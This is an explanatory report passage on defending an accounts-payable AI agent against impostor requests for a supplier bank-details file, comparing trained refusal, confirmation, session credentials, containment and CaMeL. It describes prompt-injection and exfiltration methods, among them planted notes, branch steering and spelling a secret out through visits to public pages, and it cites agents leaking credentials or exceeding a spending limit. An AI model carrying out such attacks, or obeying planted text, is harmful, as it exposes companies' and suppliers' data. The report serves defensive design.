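An alternative is a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that a recipient can check without a shared login service. South and colleagues describe an approach in which an organisation can sign a credential about a person or an agent, and the holder can disclose only the details that a task needs. An audit firm could certify that someone works on the company's audit without revealing other clients. The company would need to know the firm's genuine signing key in advance, and the firm would have to withdraw the credential promptly if the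 auditor left.

The auditor might also send the request through their own agent. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for messages between agents at different organisations. The sender's organisation signs the whole message, including both addresses, and the recipient's organisation stores it with the signature. The receiving agent can verify the message later, even if the sending agent has gone offline. In a test on a single machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds to the median delivery time compared with a direct connection.

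The signature proves which domain sent the message and that nobody has changed it, as DKIM does for email. Qiu and colleagues leave the identity and business permissions of the message's author to other mechanisms. A fraudster with a lookalike domain could sign valid messages from it, so the accounts-payable company would need a list of its audit firms' real domains. It would also need to check the named auditor and the requested columns against the audit plan before its own login service issued a credential for the export.

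## What each defence stops, misses and costs

Trained refusal, second-channel confirmation and session credentials are meant to stop the agent from acting on a false request. Containment limits what the attacker gains when one succeeds anyway. If the accounts-payable agent can send only five supplier records a day, and none to an unfamiliar outside address, an impostor who fools it gets very little.

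### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent (such as an email), and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (such as sending data to a third party). A company can't stop receiving email, so it has to restrict the sinks. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where the refund system limits the amount regardless of what the staff believe.

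OpenAI's Safe Url applies this idea to web links. Opening a link sends its full address to the website, so an attacker can try to make the agent put private data in that address. According to *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the agent opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent must try another site, or the user gets a warning. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites inadequate, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

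The Embrace The Red security blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls Safe Url a significant improvement but not a complete fix. An attacker could still assign a public page to each letter and have the agent spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order. That might leak a password but would be very slow for stealing a supplier file. Safe Url also interrupts users, who are asked to confirm every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

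Safe Url would not stop the fake audit request, because the supplier file leaves as an email attachment. The company needs similar limits in its mail and export tools. The mail tool could refuse to send attachments to outside addresses that aren't on an approved list, which the agent must not be able to edit. The export tool could cap the number of records it releases each day. If the company has 3,000 suppliers and the cap is five records a day, an impostor who goes unnoticed for 30 days gets 150 records, or 5% of the file. The cap has to count all requests together, or the impostor could get around it by using several names.

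*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes another limit, in which the agent works with placeholders and separate software fills in the real values only for a recipient who is allowed to have them. A deceived accounts-payable agent would then email a list of placeholders instead of the real values.

None of these limits reduces the harm to zero. One supplier's bank details are enough for one convincing false invoice.

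### Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, restricts how an email can influence the agent. It uses two models. A planning model reads the clerk's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. An email therefore can't add an export to the program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts values such as invoice numbers. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the company's policies.

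*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A company that uses GPT-5.5 would therefore see fewer tasks completed and no measured gain in security, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed against that model.

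In every attack that still worked, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as its user's words. The researchers added a separate channel for untrusted text, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. No attack succeeded after that, but the completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

An accounts-payable agent is a difficult case for CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that designs like CaMeL struggle when the untrusted data specifies what to do. A clerk who asks the agent to deal with the new mail leaves much of the plan to the senders. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and their version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

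The planner could prepare for different kinds of mail by writing a branch for each. But an attacker can then use false information to select a branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Suppose the program sends the supplier file whenever a message comes from internal audit. If the second model reports that the impostor's email comes from internal audit, the program sends the file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) emphasises in its definition of the problem that the attacker adds no instruction. CaMeL can guard against this with a policy on who may receive bank details, but neither Peters-Gill and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues included such policies in their tests.

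### Five impostors against four defences

The table shows how each defence performs against the five impostors who might have sent the audit request. It assumes that software requires confirmation for every export of bank details, that session credentials follow the audit plan, and that containment blocks unapproved outside recipients and caps exports. "Measured" means an experiment tested a similar attack, though not this exact request, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the defence works.

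| Impostor | Trained refusal | Second-channel confirmation | Session credential | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside address with a familiar display name | Unreliable: agents rejected unknown addresses in ClawSafety, but Varonis' agent sent credentials to one (measured) | Stops most: strict waiting greatly reduced leaks in Zhang and Yang's simulation (measured) | Stops: an email can't open an audit session (inferred) | Stops: the address is not on the approved list (inferred) |
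| Lookalike domain | Unreliable: the model may overlook a changed letter (inferred) | Stops: the question goes to the contact in the directory (inferred) | Stops: an email can't open an audit session (inferred) | Stops: software compares the domain exactly (inferred) |
| Hijacked internal account | Unreliable: emails that seemed to come from a colleague worked in 45% to 75% of ClawSafety cases (measured) | Stops, unless the intruder also controls the second channel (inferred) | Stops, unless the stolen password also opens the portal (inferred) | Limits the loss: the cap applies, but the recipient looks legitimate (inferred) |
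| Text planted in a shared document | Stops most known attacks on the best models, but plain false statements can pass (measured) | Stops: the export triggers the check, wherever the request came from (inferred) | Stops actions outside the credential but not misuse within it (measured) | Stops most: CaMeL cut attack success to 0.2% (measured) |
| Real employee who exceeds their role | Misses, unless the agent can look up the employee's role (inferred) | Misses if only the employee has to confirm (inferred) | Stops, if the audit plan is correct (inferred) | Limits the loss: only the cap applies (inferred) |

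The two outside senders are the easiest to stop because a company can check their addresses against a list, without anyone having to judge whether the email is convincing.

A request from a hijacked account is much harder to detect, because everything the agent can inspect is genuine. Published tests provide little evidence on this case. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) examined nine prompt-injection benchmarks. Two of the main ones, AgentDojo and IPIArena, do not specify whether the system under attack trusts the source of the planted text. A low attack success rate on either is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist a request from a colleague's stolen mailbox.

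Blocking outside recipients does not help when an intruder has access to the real auditor's mailbox, because the intruder can have the file sent there and read it. A CaMeL policy that lets this auditor receive bank details would also permit that email. To keep the file from the intruder, the workflow has to require proof of identity that someone with only the mailbox password cannot provide, such as approval of a prompt on the auditor's phone.

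Even that extra proof doesn't stop an employee who exceeds their role, because the employee has the phone, the password and the right to use both. Source-and-sink analysis also detects little in this case, because it looks for untrusted content combined with a dangerous action. The employee's message comes from a trusted source, and sending files to colleagues is routine.

Some defences check only that the auditor sent the message, while others also check that the auditor is entitled to what they asked for. Checking identity alone can be reasonable in a company of four people whose only accountant may see everything. In the manufacturer's case, an auditor's entitlement changes with each assignment, so the company needs a record of who may have what. Chang and colleagues argue more generally that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction it contains.

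The record may also have to cover the contents of a file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. A planted note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history shows that anything is wrong. The researchers built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

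### What a month of checks costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accounts-payable mailbox receives 20,000 messages a month, including 200 genuine requests for sensitive data or changes and 2 fraudulent ones. Each confirmation takes three minutes of staff time.

| Policy | Confirmations | Staff time | Share of confirmations that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every message | 20,000 | 1,000 hours | 0.01% |
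| Confirm sensitive requests | 202 | About 10 hours | 1% |
| Confirm only sensitive requests outside the audit plan | 22 | About 1 hour | 9% |

Confirming every message would occupy about six full-time employees. It would take 990 more hours than confirming only the sensitive requests and would catch no additional fraud, since both fraudulent messages are already among those requests. Confirming the other messages would help only if the company's rule had missed a sensitive request.

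The last row assumes that 180 of the 200 genuine requests come through the portal with a session credential. The other 20 still need confirmation, as do the 2 fraudulent ones, because the impostor can't open a session. Not having to confirm the 180 saves nine hours a month, though someone has to keep the audit plan up to date. If that takes more than nine hours, the company saves no staff time, but its approvers still see far fewer routine requests.

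Confirming requests takes staff time and also delays the requests. If people take four hours on average to answer, the 200 genuine requests wait a total of 800 hours, even though the confirmations take only 10 hours of work. A quarterly audit can usually wait four hours, but a supplier who needs a correction before the day's payment run may not be able to. How much delay to accept is a business decision that security experiments can't settle.

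The type of harm should affect that decision. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, in which a company can cancel a transaction before it takes effect. Staff could then start a payment without waiting for confirmation. They would still have to wait for the check before emailing a supplier file, since an email can't be recalled.

### Approvers who stop reading

Only two of the 202 sensitive requests are fraudulent, so if staff had to confirm every request, an approver who clicked "yes" each time would be right 99% of the time and let both frauds through.

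*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest study of this problem among people using agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and showed them one clearly dangerous command partway through each session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

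An accounts-payable approver would reach 50 prompts in about a week. The study measured attention within a single session, so it doesn't show whether a night's rest would restore it. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone protecting an employer's bank details. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the testers did so poorly that a more careful group could also perform badly.

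More informative approval prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Genuine requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
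| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The researchers acknowledge that the further gain from organising it around the consequence could be chance. At the invented month's rates, the last interface would let through about one fraud every two months, compared with about one a month for the short description, but staff would wrongly refuse about 28 genuine requests a month instead of 17. Real results would probably be worse, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave reviewers more reason to pay attention than one in a hundred would.

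Standing rules don't solve the problem if they only tell the agent to ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent that sometimes did more than they had requested. One group set 140 rules in advance, 114 of which told the agent to ask. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that the agent completed. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action individually. For the supplier file, a firm rule against sending bank details to new outside addresses would settle the matter in advance, while a rule to ask would leave the decision to a busy employee.

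Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompts had not given users enough information to judge.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing a company's approvers with planted requests that are wrong but harmless, which software would block even if someone approved them. Ten such tests a month would take the accounts-payable department half an hour and raise the share of requests that staff should refuse from 1% to about 6%.

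Approving out of habit is probably a greater danger for a finance manager who approves everyone's exports than for an auditor who confirms only their own. The auditor knows whether they asked for the file, so a prompt about a request they never made should surprise them. None of these studies tested that kind of confirmation, so it may fail less often than their results suggest.

### Whether a model may decide when to check

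Trained refusal relies on the model to recognise which requests need a check, while the other defences rely on fixed rules. The Anthropic study gives some support to the first approach. A separate classifier, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked by 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone.

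However, the text of those commands clearly showed that they were dangerous, while the fake audit request contains no such sign. Anthropic also limits case-by-case judgement. It designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The two positions are compatible if the model may add checks but not waive them. Suppose a fixed rule sends 90% of frauds for confirmation and the model flags half of the rest, for a total of 95%. If an attacker learned to fool the model every time, the total would fall to 90%, whereas it would fall to zero if the model alone decided which requests needed confirmation.

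### Requests from another company

All of these defences are harder to apply when the request comes from another organisation, such as a supplier or an outside audit firm, particularly if that organisation also uses an agent. The manufacturer can check its own people's identities through one directory and one login service. Reid and colleagues point out that no authority can issue identities to every agent on the open internet, and that a commercial platform has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control. Many agents therefore have no identity that another company can verify.

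Companies can agree on a shared identity system, but their software suppliers may implement the standards differently. Reid and colleagues find that no institution has clear responsibility for making these systems work together. Even with a shared message format, the audit firm might use a field marked "authorised" to show that its agent may send requests, while the manufacturer might read it to mean that a manager has approved the export.

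Permissions can also change while two agents are negotiating. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent starts with a spending limit of $20,000. Its company lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a deal above the new limit. The company must then go through a dispute process. The supplier export avoids this problem because the export tool checks the audit plan at every call. If something goes wrong, each company has only its own logs, and investigators may be unable to combine them into one account of who asked for what.

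Payments are further along. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a system in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and both banks recognise when an agent is making a purchase for a cardholder. Card payments already ran through a network with common rules and known members, whereas an audit firm and its client usually share no such network.

Until they do, the manufacturer can treat every outside agent as untrusted, limit what it may request and confirm sensitive requests through a contact it already has on file. Confirming a request this way takes longer than asking a colleague. If 50 of the 202 monthly confirmations involve another company and take 15 minutes each, the monthly total rises from about 10 hours to 20, not counting the time staff at the other companies spend answering.
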